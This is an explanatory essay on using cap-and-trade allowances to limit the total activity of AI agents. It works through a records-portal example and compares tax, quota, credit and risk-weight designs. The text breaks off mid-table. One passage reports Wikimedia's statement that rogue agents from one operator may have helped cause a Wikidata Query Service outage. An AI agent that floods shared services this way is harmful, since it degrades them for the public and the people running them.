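# Cap-and-trade allowances for the aggregate activity of AI agents

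## What a cap with tradable allowances is

Cap-and-trade limits the total amount of an activity and lets trading determine who carries it out. A regulator sets the limit, or cap, and divides it into allowances, each permitting one unit of the activity. Holders can use their allowances or sell them. Governments have used this method for sulphur dioxide from power stations, fish catches, airport landing slots and, in some cities, taxi licences. For artificial intelligence, it would cover agents, which are AI systems that take actions in the world, such as sending requests, placing orders or running code. The allowances would belong to the operators, the firms or people who run the agents.

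### Acceptable requests that add up to too many

Courts have long faced a small version of the problem that such a cap is meant to solve. A vexatious litigant files one meritless claim after another, and although the litigant is entitled to file each of them, together they overwhelm the court. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses this case to explain what agents may do to public services in general. Filing used to take enough time and skill to keep such litigants rare. With agents, it takes much less of both for everybody, including people with good claims. The paper collects 84 recent surges in demand, from 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. For example, some German social courts attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims.

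The collection shows where people close to a service suspect AI, but it cannot show how much of any surge AI caused. Some of the series began to climb before ChatGPT was released. In almost all the cases, people had a language model write the text and did the rest of the procedure by hand. The data do not yet include agents that navigate government websites on their own, so an overloaded portal like the one described below is still a projection.

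Public records requests come closer to the case of many senders who each send a moderate number. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026), the clerk of Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, used to hear from the data company SmartProcure about once a year. Its requests became quarterly, and then other companies began to write monthly or more often. No single company's rate looks excessive from Panton, but SmartProcure and another firm, Pursuit, each send roughly 180,000 requests a year across the country. In Ann Arbor, Michigan, yearly requests rose from 581 in 2021 to 937 in 2025. A limit on each sender would have done little for the clerk unless it was very tight, because the number of senders was also growing.

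The same thing happens on shared servers at a much larger scale. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* reports a 50% increase in bandwidth use since January 2024, caused mainly by bots. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) explains that Wikipedia copes easily with short bursts of traffic but is strained by the constant mass of automated requests. By contrast, an outage in May 2026 may have involved a single operator. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) relays Wikimedia's statement that heavy traffic from OpenAI's rogue agents may have contributed to a partial failure of its Wikidata Query Service. If so, one operator's agents were behaving improperly, and the natural remedy is an ordinary limit on that operator. A cap on total traffic is meant for cases where every operator keeps to its own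 limit but the limits add up to more than the service can handle.

### A portal with two operators

Suppose a public-records portal can serve 500,000 agent requests an hour, or 12 million a day if they arrive evenly, and two operators use it. Operator A values its *x*-th million daily requests at 10 − *x* dollars per thousand requests, and operator B values its *x*-th million at 6 − *x*. The values fall because each operator first looks up the records it needs most.

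With no charge and no cap, an operator sends requests until the next one is worth nothing to it. A stops at 10 million a day and B at 6 million. Either operator alone would fit within the portal's 12 million, but together they send 16 million.

Suppose that the agency in charge of the portal caps the total at 10 million a day. (It leaves 2 million of capacity spare because real traffic bunches at certain hours.) If allowances cost *p* dollars per thousand, A will want 10 − *p* million of them and B will want 6 − *p* million. The market clears when the two amounts add up to the cap:

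(10 − *p*) + (6 − *p*) = 10, so *p* = 3.

The price settles at $3 per thousand requests. A uses 7 million allowances and B uses 3 million.

### The cycle of a scheme

The legal scholar Schwartz describes a typical scheme in *Condensed Version of Marketable Permit Report*. The regulator first decides how much of the activity to permit in each compliance period, the span of time over which activity and allowances must match. For the portal, the period is a day and the quantity is 10 million requests.

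The regulator then issues allowances for exactly that quantity. It can auction them, distribute them by lottery, or hand them out by a rule such as past use. Suppose the portal's agency gives each operator 5 million for free.

A and B can then trade directly or through an exchange, while the regulator keeps a register of who holds what. The regulator also has to decide whether outsiders may trade. *Marketable Permits* (2017), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, explains that brokers and speculators make it easier to find a buyer or seller but also raise the risk that somebody corners the market. If the rules let members of the public buy allowances, they can retire them unused, which effectively lowers the cap.

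Somebody has to meter the activity. A portal can easily count requests, but attributing each one to the right operator is harder, because an operator whose agents work through a thousand anonymous accounts would look like a thousand small users. Schmitz and colleagues similarly note that a service can enforce rate limits automatically once it has strong identity verification.

At the end of the period, each operator surrenders (hands in) allowances to cover the requests its agents sent, and the regulator cancels them. A hands in 7 million and B 3 million. The cycle then repeats with the next day's allowances.

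An operator whose activity exceeds its allowances must face consequences. ACUS mentions several, from making the operator buy the missing allowances to imposing sanctions, and advises agencies to make the sanctions heavy enough to deter shortfalls. In the portal example, if the only consequence were a fine of $2 per thousand requests, nobody would pay $3 for an allowance. A would send 8 million requests and B would send 4 million, which together is 2 million over the cap of 10 million.

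In these markets, firms that comply want the regulator to catch those that do not, because cheating lowers the price of the allowances that compliant firms hold. Schwartz reports that the American acid rain market, which covered sulphur dioxide, reached nearly 100% compliance with only about 100 staff at the Environmental Protection Agency. He also reports that tradable catch shares raised administrative costs in some fisheries, so these markets are not always cheap to run.

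### Why trade equalises marginal values

Under the agency's even split, A and B each have allowances for 5 million requests. A's marginal value (what one more thousand requests would be worth to it) is $5, and B's is $1. At any price between the two, both gain if B sells allowances to A. As they trade, A's marginal value falls and B's rises. They stop when both values reach $3, because no further trade would leave both of them better off at any price.

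Making *x* million requests is worth 1,000 × (10*x* − *x*²/2) dollars a day to A and 1,000 × (6*x* − *x*²/2) to B. Under the even split, A's requests are worth $37,500 and B's $17,500, for a total of $55,000. After the trade, A's 7 million are worth $45,500 and B's 3 million $13,500, for a total of $59,000. A pays B $6,000 for 2 million allowances that are worth $8,000 to A and $4,000 to B, so each is $2,000 a day better off. The portal still serves the same number of requests.

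No other division of the 10 million requests gives a higher total value. If A used 8 million and B used 2 million, A's last thousand requests would be worth $2 to A, while another thousand would be worth $4 to B, and the total would fall to $58,000.

| Arrangement | A's requests (millions a day) | B's requests (millions a day) | Total (millions a day) | Value to operators ($ a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
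| No cap, if the portal could serve everything | 10 | 6 | 16 | 68,000 |
| Fixed quotas, equal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 55,000 |
| Fixed quotas, in proportion to uncapped traffic | 6.25 | 3.75 | 10 | 58,438 |
| Tradable allowances | 7 | 3 | 10 | 59,000 |

The final division does not depend on who receives the allowances at the start. If the agency had given all 10 million to A, A would still have sold 3 million to B, because it could earn more from selling them than from using them. Schwartz borrows an analogy with ticket scalpers, who charge the going price for a ticket whether they bought it or found it on the ground, although their profit differs. The argument holds only in a competitive market where bargaining costs little and nobody can move the price alone. Two operators would not make such a market, so treating A and B as if they took the price as given is reasonable only if each stands for many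 operators of the same kind.

"Value" here means only what an operator would pay, which depends on how much money the operator has as well as on how much good its requests do. If A were a data broker and B a legal-aid charity, the move from 5 million requests each to 7 million for A and 3 million for B would still count as a gain of $4,000. B would have agreed to the sale and been paid for it, but its clients would have fewer records.

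### Taxes, quotas and credits

A tax on requests could produce the same traffic. If the portal charged $3 per thousand requests, A would send 7 million and B 3 million, just as under the cap. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, a charge set to reflect the harm an activity does to others. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on model use at the point of sale, but to address lost tax revenue and falling living standards rather than congestion.

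A tax and a cap produce different results when demand changes. Suppose A finds a new line of business, and its *x*-th million requests are now worth 14 − *x*. With the fee still at $3, A sends 11 million and B sends 3 million, for a total of 14 million, which is more than the portal can serve. Under the cap, the total stays at 10 million and the price rises to $5, with A sending 9 million and B 1 million. A tax fixes the price and leaves the quantity to the market, and a cap does the reverse. An agency that knew every operator's demand could reach the same result either way, but no agency knows this for AI agents, whose numbers can change overnight.

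Auctioning allowances raises money, as a tax does. At $3 per thousand, the portal's agency would collect $30,000 a day, the same as from the fee. Schwartz argues that an auction still differs from a tax because the cap limits the activity, however the regulator distributes the allowances. The distinction matters legally in the United States, where only Congress can levy taxes.

Fixed quotas limit the total as firmly as a cap with trading does, and they are simpler and more familiar. Schmitz and colleagues list rate caps for each claimant among the measures that governments have used against earlier surges. But quotas provide no way to move requests to the operator that values them more. The resulting loss depends on how well the regulator guesses the best split. In the portal example, equal quotas lose $4,000 a day, quotas in proportion to uncapped traffic lose only about $560, and an agency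 that happened to choose 7 million and 3 million would lose nothing. The case for trade is therefore strongest where operators differ greatly in ways the regulator cannot see, or where their needs change faster than it can revise the quotas.

Pollution markets suggest that the savings from trading can be large. Schwartz illustrates the principle with one plant that can cut a ton of greenhouse gas for $1 and another that would have to spend $1,000. Ordering each to cut a ton costs $1,001, while letting the second plant pay the first to cut both tons costs $2. Trading among refineries during the phase-out of leaded petrol saved about $250 million a year, or 20% of the total cost. Estimates of the savings from the acid rain market range from 15% to 90%. That wide range is a reason to be cautious about all such figures, since each compares real costs with a guess at what inflexible rules would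 have cost. In Alaska's halibut and sablefish fisheries, tradable shares lowered operating costs but also led to layoffs that hit small fishers and communities hardest.

Credit programmes closely resemble cap-and-trade. The regulator sets a baseline for each firm, and firms that stay below it earn credits for the difference, while firms that go above it have to buy credits. Unlike cap-and-trade, this arrangement doesn't limit the total, as Bornstein and Bedi (2026) point out in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, and that is the difference that matters most here. If A and B each have a baseline of 5 million requests, they will end up at 7 million and 3 million, as before. But if operator C arrives, it gets the same baseline, and the permitted total rises from 10 million to 15 million. A fourth operator raises it to 20 million. Because new operators can start up so cheaply with AI agents, a limit that grows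 with their number does little to restrain total activity.

Some credit systems try to close this gap by requiring newcomers to buy credits for everything they add, under a goal such as no net increase. This keeps the total from rising only if each credit represents a real reduction. Otherwise an operator could sell credits for requests it never meant to send, which is why ACUS insists on verification. ACUS treats rate-based trading as a separate type, in which the regulator limits activity relative to output, such as pollution per unit of electricity. A portal might allow 20 requests for every record it delivers. That would discourage wasteful agents, but the permitted traffic would double if the number of records doubled.

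### When a cap is worth having

Even a well-designed cap prevents some requests that somebody wanted to make. In the portal example, the 6 million requests that no longer arrive were worth $9,000 a day to the operators, the difference between $68,000 and $59,000. The agency should expand the portal if it could serve all 16 million requests for less than that. Schmitz and colleagues favour added capacity for much the same reason, but concede that it takes longer than a surge allows. They expect simple measures such as fees to stop most floods, but also to deter poorer and less digitally skilled people. Allowances that cost money would have the same drawback wherever operators passed the cost on to the public. The law may forbid passing it on for some services, since many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications.

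ACUS lists conditions under which tradable permits tend to be suitable. The regulator must be able to define the activity and know enough to set its level. Compliance costs should differ between firms by more than the cost of trading. The market needs enough informed participants, and the overall level of the activity should matter more than who engages in it or where. Requests to a single server fit the last condition well because similar requests use about the same amount of capacity. Requests to thousands of town clerks do not fit it, because a national cap on records requests could be met even if half of the permitted total went to one town, such as Panton.

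Whether agents meet the other conditions is untested. Searches of the research literature and the web in December 2026 found several proposals for AI but no scheme in operation. Bornstein and Bedi would issue yearly allowances for the power that companies use to run their models for customers. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes permits for the computing power used in high-stakes training runs, with riskier developers needing more of them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, countries cap their production of robots and computing hardware and sell tradable permits for it, which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likens to a tax on capital. All three proposals would cap machines, or the power or computation that machines use, but an agent needs very little of either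 to file a court claim that takes up a judge's morning.

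## What one allowance would permit an agent to do

One allowance per request suited the portal, where similar requests use about the same capacity. A regulator with a wider aim has to decide what to count. It could count requests or other actions, tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes), computation, energy, robots, or the expected loss from what an agent does. A unit suits a market if someone can meter it, if it rises and falls with the harm the regulator wants to limit, and if each unit does the same amount of harm no matter who uses it or where.

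### Why trade needs interchangeable units

If an activity does more damage in some places than in others, trading allowances can increase the damage without changing the total amount of activity. Weisbach's *Regulatory Trading* (2023) gives the example of two plants that emit a toxic chemical. Each plant can safely emit up to 50 units, so the government gives each one 50 allowances. The plant that can cut emissions more cheaply sells 25 allowances to the other, and the plants then emit 25 and 75 units. The total is still 100, but the second plant's neighbours are exposed to an unsafe level. The same trade in carbon dioxide would not have increased the damage, because the gas mixes evenly in the atmosphere and a ton from Ohio has the same effect as a ton from China.

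A local concentration of harm is called a hot spot. By Weisbach's definition, a hot spot arises only if an extra unit does more harm from one source than from another. Unequal suffering alone does not create one: climate change hurts hot and poor countries most, but it does so wherever the emissions come from, so trading allowances does not make the harm worse.

Weisbach uses hot spots to help explain why regulatory trading is common in environmental law and rare elsewhere. American regulators allow trading in air pollutants, fuel economy, wetlands and the habitat of endangered species. Outside environmental law, he finds only isolated cases, such as taxi and liquor licences. Part of the reason is that environmental rules tend to have much larger costs and benefits than other rules, which makes a market worth the expense. In other areas, the harm is too local or too hard to measure for trading.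 In a few, such as the energy efficiency of appliances, he sees no explanation for the lack of trading except inertia.

Some rules also lose their purpose once firms can trade, so allowances are suitable only where the regulator cares about a total. If a restaurant that pays $20 an hour could sell its surplus to one that pays $10, a minimum wage of $15 would become an average wage of $15. Many rules for AI agents are minimums of this kind. For example, a law might require every agent to have a person who can stop it. An operator that bought its way out of this duty would still have agents that nobody could stop, however careful the seller was.

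Even where it does, agents can produce hot spots, as when half of a national cap on records requests goes to Panton. Environmental regulators have tried or considered several remedies, and each would work somewhat differently for agents:

- **Separate markets.** Each office could have its own allowances, as the portal does. This protects every office, but a market for requests to Panton would have very few buyers and sellers.
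- **Local limits on trade.** The regulator could block any trade that pushes a location above a set level. For pollution, somebody has to model the effects of each trade. A records office could simply refuse requests above its limit, but then the local limit would protect the clerk and the national allowance would add little.
- **Exchange rates.** A request to a small office could cost more allowances than a request to a large one. In pollution markets, an exact system needs a separate rate for every pair of polluters, which for 100 polluters means 4,950 rates. Agents would need only one rate per office if the burden depends on who receives a request and not on who sends it.

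The American acid rain market had none of these precautions, yet the hot spots of acid rain that analysts had feared in parts of the East did not appear. The Midwestern plants expected to cause them were old and therefore the cheapest to replace. A market for agents might still develop hot spots, since many operators may most want to reach the same few services.

### The candidate units

The easiest units to count are often poor measures of harm. In American wetlands markets, developers who destroy a wetland can pay to restore another, and the usual unit of exchange is the acre. Acres are easy to measure, but they differ in how much they do for flood control or wildlife. Weisbach cites research suggesting that the trading has reduced these benefits. The candidate units for agents have similar weaknesses.

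| Unit | Can somebody meter it in 2026? | Does it track the harm? | Is one unit like another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests or actions | Yes, where a service receives them | Well for the load on that service, poorly for other harms | Only among similar requests to the same service |
| Tokens | Yes, at the large commercial providers | Only if harm grows with the amount of text or reasoning | No, a token takes more computation in a larger model |
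| Computation | Yes, in data centres, though outside audits are still a proposal | Loosely | As a physical quantity, after conversion between chips |
| Energy | Yes for a data centre, no for a single request | Well for electricity demand, poorly for what agents do | For carbon, only if the electricity comes from similar sources |
| Robots | Yes, once the law defines a robot | Loosely | No |
| Expected loss | Only by estimate | Yes, if the estimates are right | Yes, if the estimates are right |

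**Requests and actions.** Online services already count requests. GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, allows an ordinary logged-in user 5,000 requests an hour, according to its *Rate limits for the REST API*. Each reply includes the number remaining. GitHub also limits requests by the minute and allows no more than 100 at once, since an hour's worth of requests in one second would strain its servers more than the same number spread out. A market with daily allowances would need similar limits.

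The amount of work in a request varies, even on one service. GitHub's system for large files handles 100 files per request by default, so a limit of 3,000 requests a minute lets a user transfer 300,000 files a minute. If operators had to pay for each request, they would have a reason to pack more into it. The consequences of an agent's actions vary even more. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, compares a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract. Each is a single action by a purchasing agent, but the possible losses differ greatly. Weisbach raises the same difficulty about a market in personal data, asking whether the purchase of a toy is as large a unit of data as an intimate web search. He suspects that such measurement problems may be too great to overcome.

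**Tokens.** *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon can meter when customers use their models. All four count the tokens in each request, and they count reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens. OpenAI publishes limits on requests and tokens per minute and per day for each customer organisation and model. Ansari concludes that providers could soon comply with a rule requiring this kind of accounting. This conclusion assumes that providers cooperate, and it doesn't cover models that people run on their own machines.

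Tokens measure how much a model reads and writes, which may have little to do with the damage it causes. A meritless court claim takes about as many tokens as a good one. Tokens also don't measure computation consistently. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a query and answer of 750 tokens take about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations on a model with half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). By the same method, a model a tenth of that size would need a tenth of the operations.

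*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes governing deployed agents through budgets of computation, metered in tokens, running time and tool use. People affected by an agent would contribute for or against its continued operation, and the result would determine its budget. The proposal covers only agents whose effects grow with computation and can be reversed. Chandra and colleagues consider a market inappropriate for catastrophic or irreversible harm. Their scheme would therefore exclude an agent that can delete a hospital's records with one short command.

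**Computation.** As Christoph points out, cloud companies already meter, log and bill computation, down to an hour on a single chip. But a regulator also has to trust the figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computation among research, customer service and other uses, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland's aim is to slow AI development, but a market in computation would need much the same records.

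In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a procedure for reporting how a company uses its computation. The company logs each job's chip-hours, chip type, time and user. It converts the different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It then sorts the jobs by purpose, estimates how much of its hardware stood idle and publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. A third party audits the result. Dean and Larsen consider this procedure too weak by itself, but they estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. No audit has yet tested that estimate. The published shares would show how much computation went to customers, but not what the customers' agents did with it.

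An allowance could permit a set amount of energy use. None of the four providers that Ansari examined reports how much energy a single request uses, but Bornstein and Bedi's proposal would not need per-request figures because its allowances are yearly. Since the cap would exclude training, however, somebody would have to separate the energy used for training from the energy used to serve customers, as the proposed disclosures do for computation.

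Under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, the number of operations a company may carry out is its power allowance divided by the power it needs per operation. If the company halves the power per operation, it can do twice as many. This suits their aim of rewarding efficiency and lowering emissions. It would not help a court or a records office, because more efficient chips would let agents submit more claims under the same cap. Even for emissions, energy is an imperfect unit, since electricity from a dam releases far less carbon than electricity from a coal plant.

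**Robots.** If one allowance permitted one robot, the scheme would need a definition of a robot. Marwala (2018), in *On Robot Revolution and Taxation*, objects to robot taxes because robots are hard to define. Existing statistics do not resolve this difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a count of 4.664 million industrial robots in use in 2024, but adds that this is not a count of fully autonomous AI systems. Most of these machines do repetitive work in structured surroundings.

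In the *AI 2040* scenario, as quoted in the commentary *Plan A by AI 2040*, the United States caps robots at 80 million in 2032, and a permit for one costs about $200,000. The commentator would expect a higher price. At either price, builders would have a strong reason to make each robot as large and capable as the rules allow. The permit covers building a robot, not using it, so a robot that works around the clock needs no more permits than one that stands idle.

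### Risk weights

A regulator can keep a unit that is easy to meter and adjust for the fact that some uses of it are more harmful than others. Christoph's permits for high-stakes training runs do this with a risk weight, which multiplies the number of permits required for each unit of computation. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and risk of misuse, and the developer's weight rises or falls depending on what they find. This gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety.

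With weights, total computation can rise under the same cap. Suppose there are 100 permits and two developers each use 50 units of computation at a weight of 1. One improves its safeguards, and the evaluators lower its weight to 0.5. It now needs only 25 permits and sells the other 25 to its rival, which uses them to run 25 more units. Total computation rises from 100 units to 125. If the safeguards halved the risk per unit, total risk has stayed the same. If the evaluators were wrong and the safeguards changed nothing, total risk has risen by a quarter even though both developers complied fully.

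Christoph acknowledges limits to the analogy with carbon markets. "Compute is not harm," he writes, and he would use permits alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular applications. He also warns that governments could use the monitoring to spy on private innovation. Carbon markets took years to calibrate, and he expects difficulties with computation permits too, starting with which runs count as high-stakes. He cites the precedent of banking, where regulators require more capital for riskier assets and face similar trade-offs between what they can measure and what banks can game.

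For agents, the obvious choice is to weight actions by type. Suppose the records portal starts to let agents change records as well as read them, and each change uses as much capacity as five reads. Operators A and B want only to read, and their demand is unchanged. A new operator, C, wants only to make changes and values its *y*-th million daily changes at 24 − 10*y* dollars per thousand. The agency still issues 10 million allowances a day, and the portal can still handle the equivalent of 12 million reads.

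If a read costs one allowance and a change costs five, C makes changes until the next thousand is worth only 5*p* dollars to it, where *p* is the price of a thousand allowances. The market clears when

(10 − *p*) + (6 − *p*) + 5 × (24 − 5*p*)/10 = 10, so *p* = 4.

A and B together make 8 million reads, and C makes 400,000 changes. The load on the portal is equivalent to 10 million reads, as the agency intended. The next table shows what happens with other weights.

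| Allowances per change | Price ($ per thousand allowances) | Reads (millions a day) | Changes (millions a day) | Actual load (equivalent in millions of reads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 4.55 | 6.9 | 1.03 | 12.1 |
| 5 (correct) | 4.00 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

In every row, the operators surrender 10 million allowances. If the agency treats all requests alike, C makes five times as many changes as it should, and the load is 80% above the intended level. An audit error of 6% would be minor by comparison. The price is $4 whether the weight is 1 or 5, so an agency that watched only the price and the number of allowances surrendered would see nothing wrong. A weight of 3 is a smaller mistake, but it still pushes the load just past what the portal can handle.

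Too high a weight prevents useful changes. At ten allowances per change, C would have to pay $30 per thousand changes, but even its most valuable ones are worth only $24 per thousand, so it makes none. The portal is safe, but the value of all requests to the operators falls from $60,800 to $59,000 a day, and people who needed C to correct their records are left without its help.

GitHub uses the same weights for one of its limits. Most requests that read data count as one point, most that change data count as five, and a user may use up to 900 points a minute. Some requests have other weights, which GitHub does not publish, and it can change these limits without notice. That may suit a company protecting its own servers, but a buyer of allowances has to know what the allowances will cover. If the portal's agency corrected its weight from 3 to 5, the allowances that C already held would cover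 40% fewer changes.

### Expected loss as the unit

The portal's agency can find the right weight by measuring how much work its servers do. For money lost or data leaked, it would have to estimate the damage. Mohammadi proposes an account that does this for all of one owner's agents. Before an agent acts, trusted software estimates the loss that would remain after any refund or cancellation and charges the account a cautious figure, such as the level that the loss would stay below 95% of the time. In Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents, this figure is 52% of the purchase price, although the average loss is only 25%. A $10,000 order would use up $5,200 of the owner's budget, and so would ten orders of $1,000. Under a count of actions, the ten orders would use up ten times as much as the single order. The simulated budget also allowed more useful work than an equally safe flat cap.

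*Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a similar system based on insurance. Software prices each action with side effects before the agent carries it out. If the price exceeds what remains of a fixed reserve, the software substitutes a safer action or escalates the decision.

Both systems depend on the quality of the estimates. Mohammadi would have a trusted registry classify each action by its tool and service, so that an agent could not describe a final payment as refundable. An action that the registry did not recognise would be charged at the highest rate that might apply. Losses can still exceed the account if the registry is wrong or many losses come at once. When 50 purchasing agents react to the same price alert, each order is riskier than it would be alone, so the same order should require more allowances on some days than on others.

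A single market would also need to express every loss in the same unit. Mohammadi allows a charge to be several numbers when lost money, lost data, interrupted service and legal exposure have no common measure. An owner can keep a separate budget for each, but a regulator would have to run a separate market for each or decide how many dollars of lost money count as much as one leaked medical file.

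## How large the cap should be when costs are uncertain

The portal's agency chose a cap of 10 million requests a day to leave some capacity spare. To justify a particular number, a regulator has to compare the value of the last permitted requests with the harm they do. Environmental economists have worked out how to do this, and what to do when the regulator can only guess at part of it. Their theory has guided carbon markets for decades, but no one has yet applied it to agents.

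### Setting the cap when everything is known

Suppose the portal slows down gradually as traffic grows, instead of failing at 12 million requests. Nobody notices a delay up to 7 million requests a day. Beyond that, every request makes other users wait a little longer. At a total of *Q* million, the marginal harm, which is the harm done by another thousand requests, is *Q* − 7 dollars.

If allowances cost *p* dollars per thousand, A and B together want 16 − 2*p* million requests. It follows that at a total of *Q* million, another thousand requests are worth 8 − *Q*/2 dollars to the operators. The best cap is the total at which marginal value equals marginal harm:

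8 − *Q*/2 = *Q* − 7, so *Q* = 10.

At 9 million, another thousand requests would be worth $3.50 and do $2 of harm, so the agency should let in more. At 11 million, they would be worth $2.50 and do $4 of harm, so it should let in fewer. With the cap at 10 million, the requests are worth $59,000 a day and the delays cost $4,500, for a net gain of $54,500. Without a cap, the requests would be worth $68,000, but the delays would cost $40,500, reducing the net gain to $27,500.

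At the best cap, an allowance costs $3 per thousand requests, which equals the marginal harm. Trading can show what requests are worth to the operators but not how much harm they cause, so somebody has to decide what an hour of a citizen's waiting is worth.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

The agency must choose its cap or charge before it knows the day's demand. If A's *x*-th million requests turn out to be worth 13 − *x* dollars per thousand instead of 10 − *x*, a fixed charge of $3 lets the total rise to 13 million, while a cap keeps it at 10 million and raises the price to $4.50. The best total would now be 11 million, so the cap allows 1 million too few requests and the charge allows 2 million too many.

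Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, derived a formula for which of the two mistakes costs less on average. He considered a regulator that wants firms to supply some amount of a useful thing, which for the portal is requests held back. The expected advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

Δ = (*s*² / 2*C*″²)(*C*″ + *B*″).

- *C*″ is the slope of marginal cost: how much the cost of holding back one more unit rises with each unit already held back.
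- *B*″ is the slope of marginal benefit. It is negative when each further unit held back prevents less harm than the one before.
- *s*² is the variance of the cost shock, a random amount that moves the whole marginal cost curve up or down.

If Δ is positive, the regulator should set a price. If it is negative, it should set a quantity.

For the portal, each extra million requests held back raises the marginal cost by $0.50, so *C*″ = 0.5. It lowers the marginal benefit by $1, so *B*″ = −1. Say that A's value is equally likely to be $3 higher or $3 lower than expected. Because B's demand doesn't change, the combined curve moves by only $1.50 in either direction, and *s*² = 2.25. The formula gives

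Δ = (2.25 / 0.5) × (0.5 − 1) = −2.25.

This is in thousands of dollars, so on average the cap is better than the charge by $2,250 a day.

Multiplying out the brackets separates the result into two terms. The first, *s*²/2*C*″, is what society gains under a charge because operators send more requests when they are valuable and fewer when they are not. Here it is $2,250 a day. The second, *s*²*B*″/2*C*″², is the extra harm from a total that varies, which is $4,500 a day. If the marginal harm rose more gently, say as 2 + *Q*/10 dollars, the best cap would still be 10 million, but the second term would shrink to $450 and the charge would be better than the cap by $1,800 a day.

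The variance affects the size of Δ but not its sign. Great uncertainty about what agents will do is therefore not in itself a reason to choose a cap, although it increases the loss from choosing wrongly. The sign depends on the slopes, and a cap is better when harm rises steeply with the total or when the value of requests falls slowly as operators make more of them. The second condition may well hold for agents. An agent that can look up another record for almost nothing may have millions of further requests that are each worth about the same. If the combined marginal value fell by 10 cents per million requests instead of 50, a $1.50 shift in that value would move the total by 15 million under a fixed charge. There seems to be no published estimate of this slope for agents.

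In climate policy the same formula usually favours a price over a cap. The harm from carbon dioxide depends on how much has built up over many decades, so a single year's emissions hardly change the harm per ton. *Combining Price and Quantity Controls to Mitigate Global Climate Change* (Pizer, 2002) simulated both policies and found that the expected gain from the best tax was five times that from the best fixed cap.

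Weitzman's result assumes that both marginal curves are straight lines over the relevant range and that a shock shifts the cost curve without changing its slope. It also assumes that the regulator knows the slopes and the variance and cannot revise its choice, while firms learn their costs before they act. Uncertainty about harm affects the comparison between a cap and a charge only if it is correlated with uncertainty about costs. On a public portal, the two may well be correlated. A scandal could send agents and citizens to the same records on the same day, making each agent request more valuable to its operator and also more harmful. A charge would then let agent traffic grow just when it did more harm, which makes the case for a cap stronger than the formula suggests.

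### Price ceilings and floors

A regulator can also combine a cap with a price. In *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty*, Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed issuing a fixed number of permits, charging a penalty for each unit of pollution beyond what the permits cover, and paying a smaller subsidy for each unused permit. No firm would pay more for a permit than the penalty or sell one for less than the subsidy, so the penalty sets a ceiling on the permit price and the subsidy sets a floor.

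The portal's agency could keep its cap of 10 million, sell extra allowances to anyone at $4 and buy back unused ones at $2. The next table compares this with a strict cap and a fixed charge. The loss is how far each policy falls short of the best total for that day. Marginal harm is again *Q* − 7.

| Value of A's *x*-th million ($ per thousand) | Best total (millions) | Strict cap of 10 million | Charge of $3 | Cap with $2 floor and $4 ceiling |
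|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 − *x* | 9 | 10 million at $1.50, loss $750 | 7 million, loss $3,000 | 9 million, no loss |
| 10 − *x* | 10 | 10 million at $3, no loss | 10 million, no loss | 10 million, no loss |
| 13 − *x* | 11 | 10 million at $4.50, loss $750 | 13 million, loss $3,000 | 11 million, no loss |
| 16 − *x* | 12 | 10 million at $6, loss $3,000 | 16 million, loss $12,000 | 14 million, loss $3,000 |

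The combined policy does best because its price rises with the total, as the marginal harm does. Its scores in the first three rows are perfect only because the example uses round numbers. In the last row, demand is so high that the price reaches its ceiling and the scheme becomes a $4 charge. The total rises to 14 million, and the loss is as large as under the strict cap, but it comes from too much activity rather than too little.

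Roberts and Spence showed that more price steps would match the harm more closely. If the agency sold the first extra million at $4 and the next million at $5, the total in the last row would be 12 million, the best possible. The agency could instead sell only a limited reserve at the ceiling, but it can guarantee only a maximum price or a maximum total, not both. With a reserve of 1 million, the total could never exceed 11 million, but in the last row the price would rise above the ceiling to $5.50.

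Some schemes have an unplanned price ceiling. If an operator can pay a fixed fine and does not have to make up the missing allowances later, the allowance price cannot rise above the fine. The $2 fine that let the portal's traffic reach 12 million was such a ceiling, set below the market price.

California's carbon market has had a minimum auction price from the start and added a firm price ceiling in 2021. That year the minimum was $17.71 a ton and the ceiling was $65. State law requires the regulator to spend the money from ceiling sales on cutting emissions elsewhere by at least a ton for every ton sold, which in principle offsets the extra emissions. A portal can't offset extra requests this way, because reducing requests to another website doesn't shorten its own queue.

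### Rules that adjust the cap

Instead of selling extra allowances at a set price, a regulator can write a rule that changes the supply when the market shows that the cap was too high or too low. The largest example is the Market Stability Reserve in the European Union's carbon market. After the recession of 2008 cut emissions, firms built up a surplus of about 2 billion allowances, and in 2013 the price fell below €5 a ton. (The collapse of 2007 had a different cause.) The reserve began to operate in 2019. Each year, the European Commission works out how many unused allowances are in circulation and changes the next auctions accordingly. The rules for this date from 2023:

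| Allowances in circulation at the end of the year | Change to auctions over the 12 months from the next September |
|---|---|
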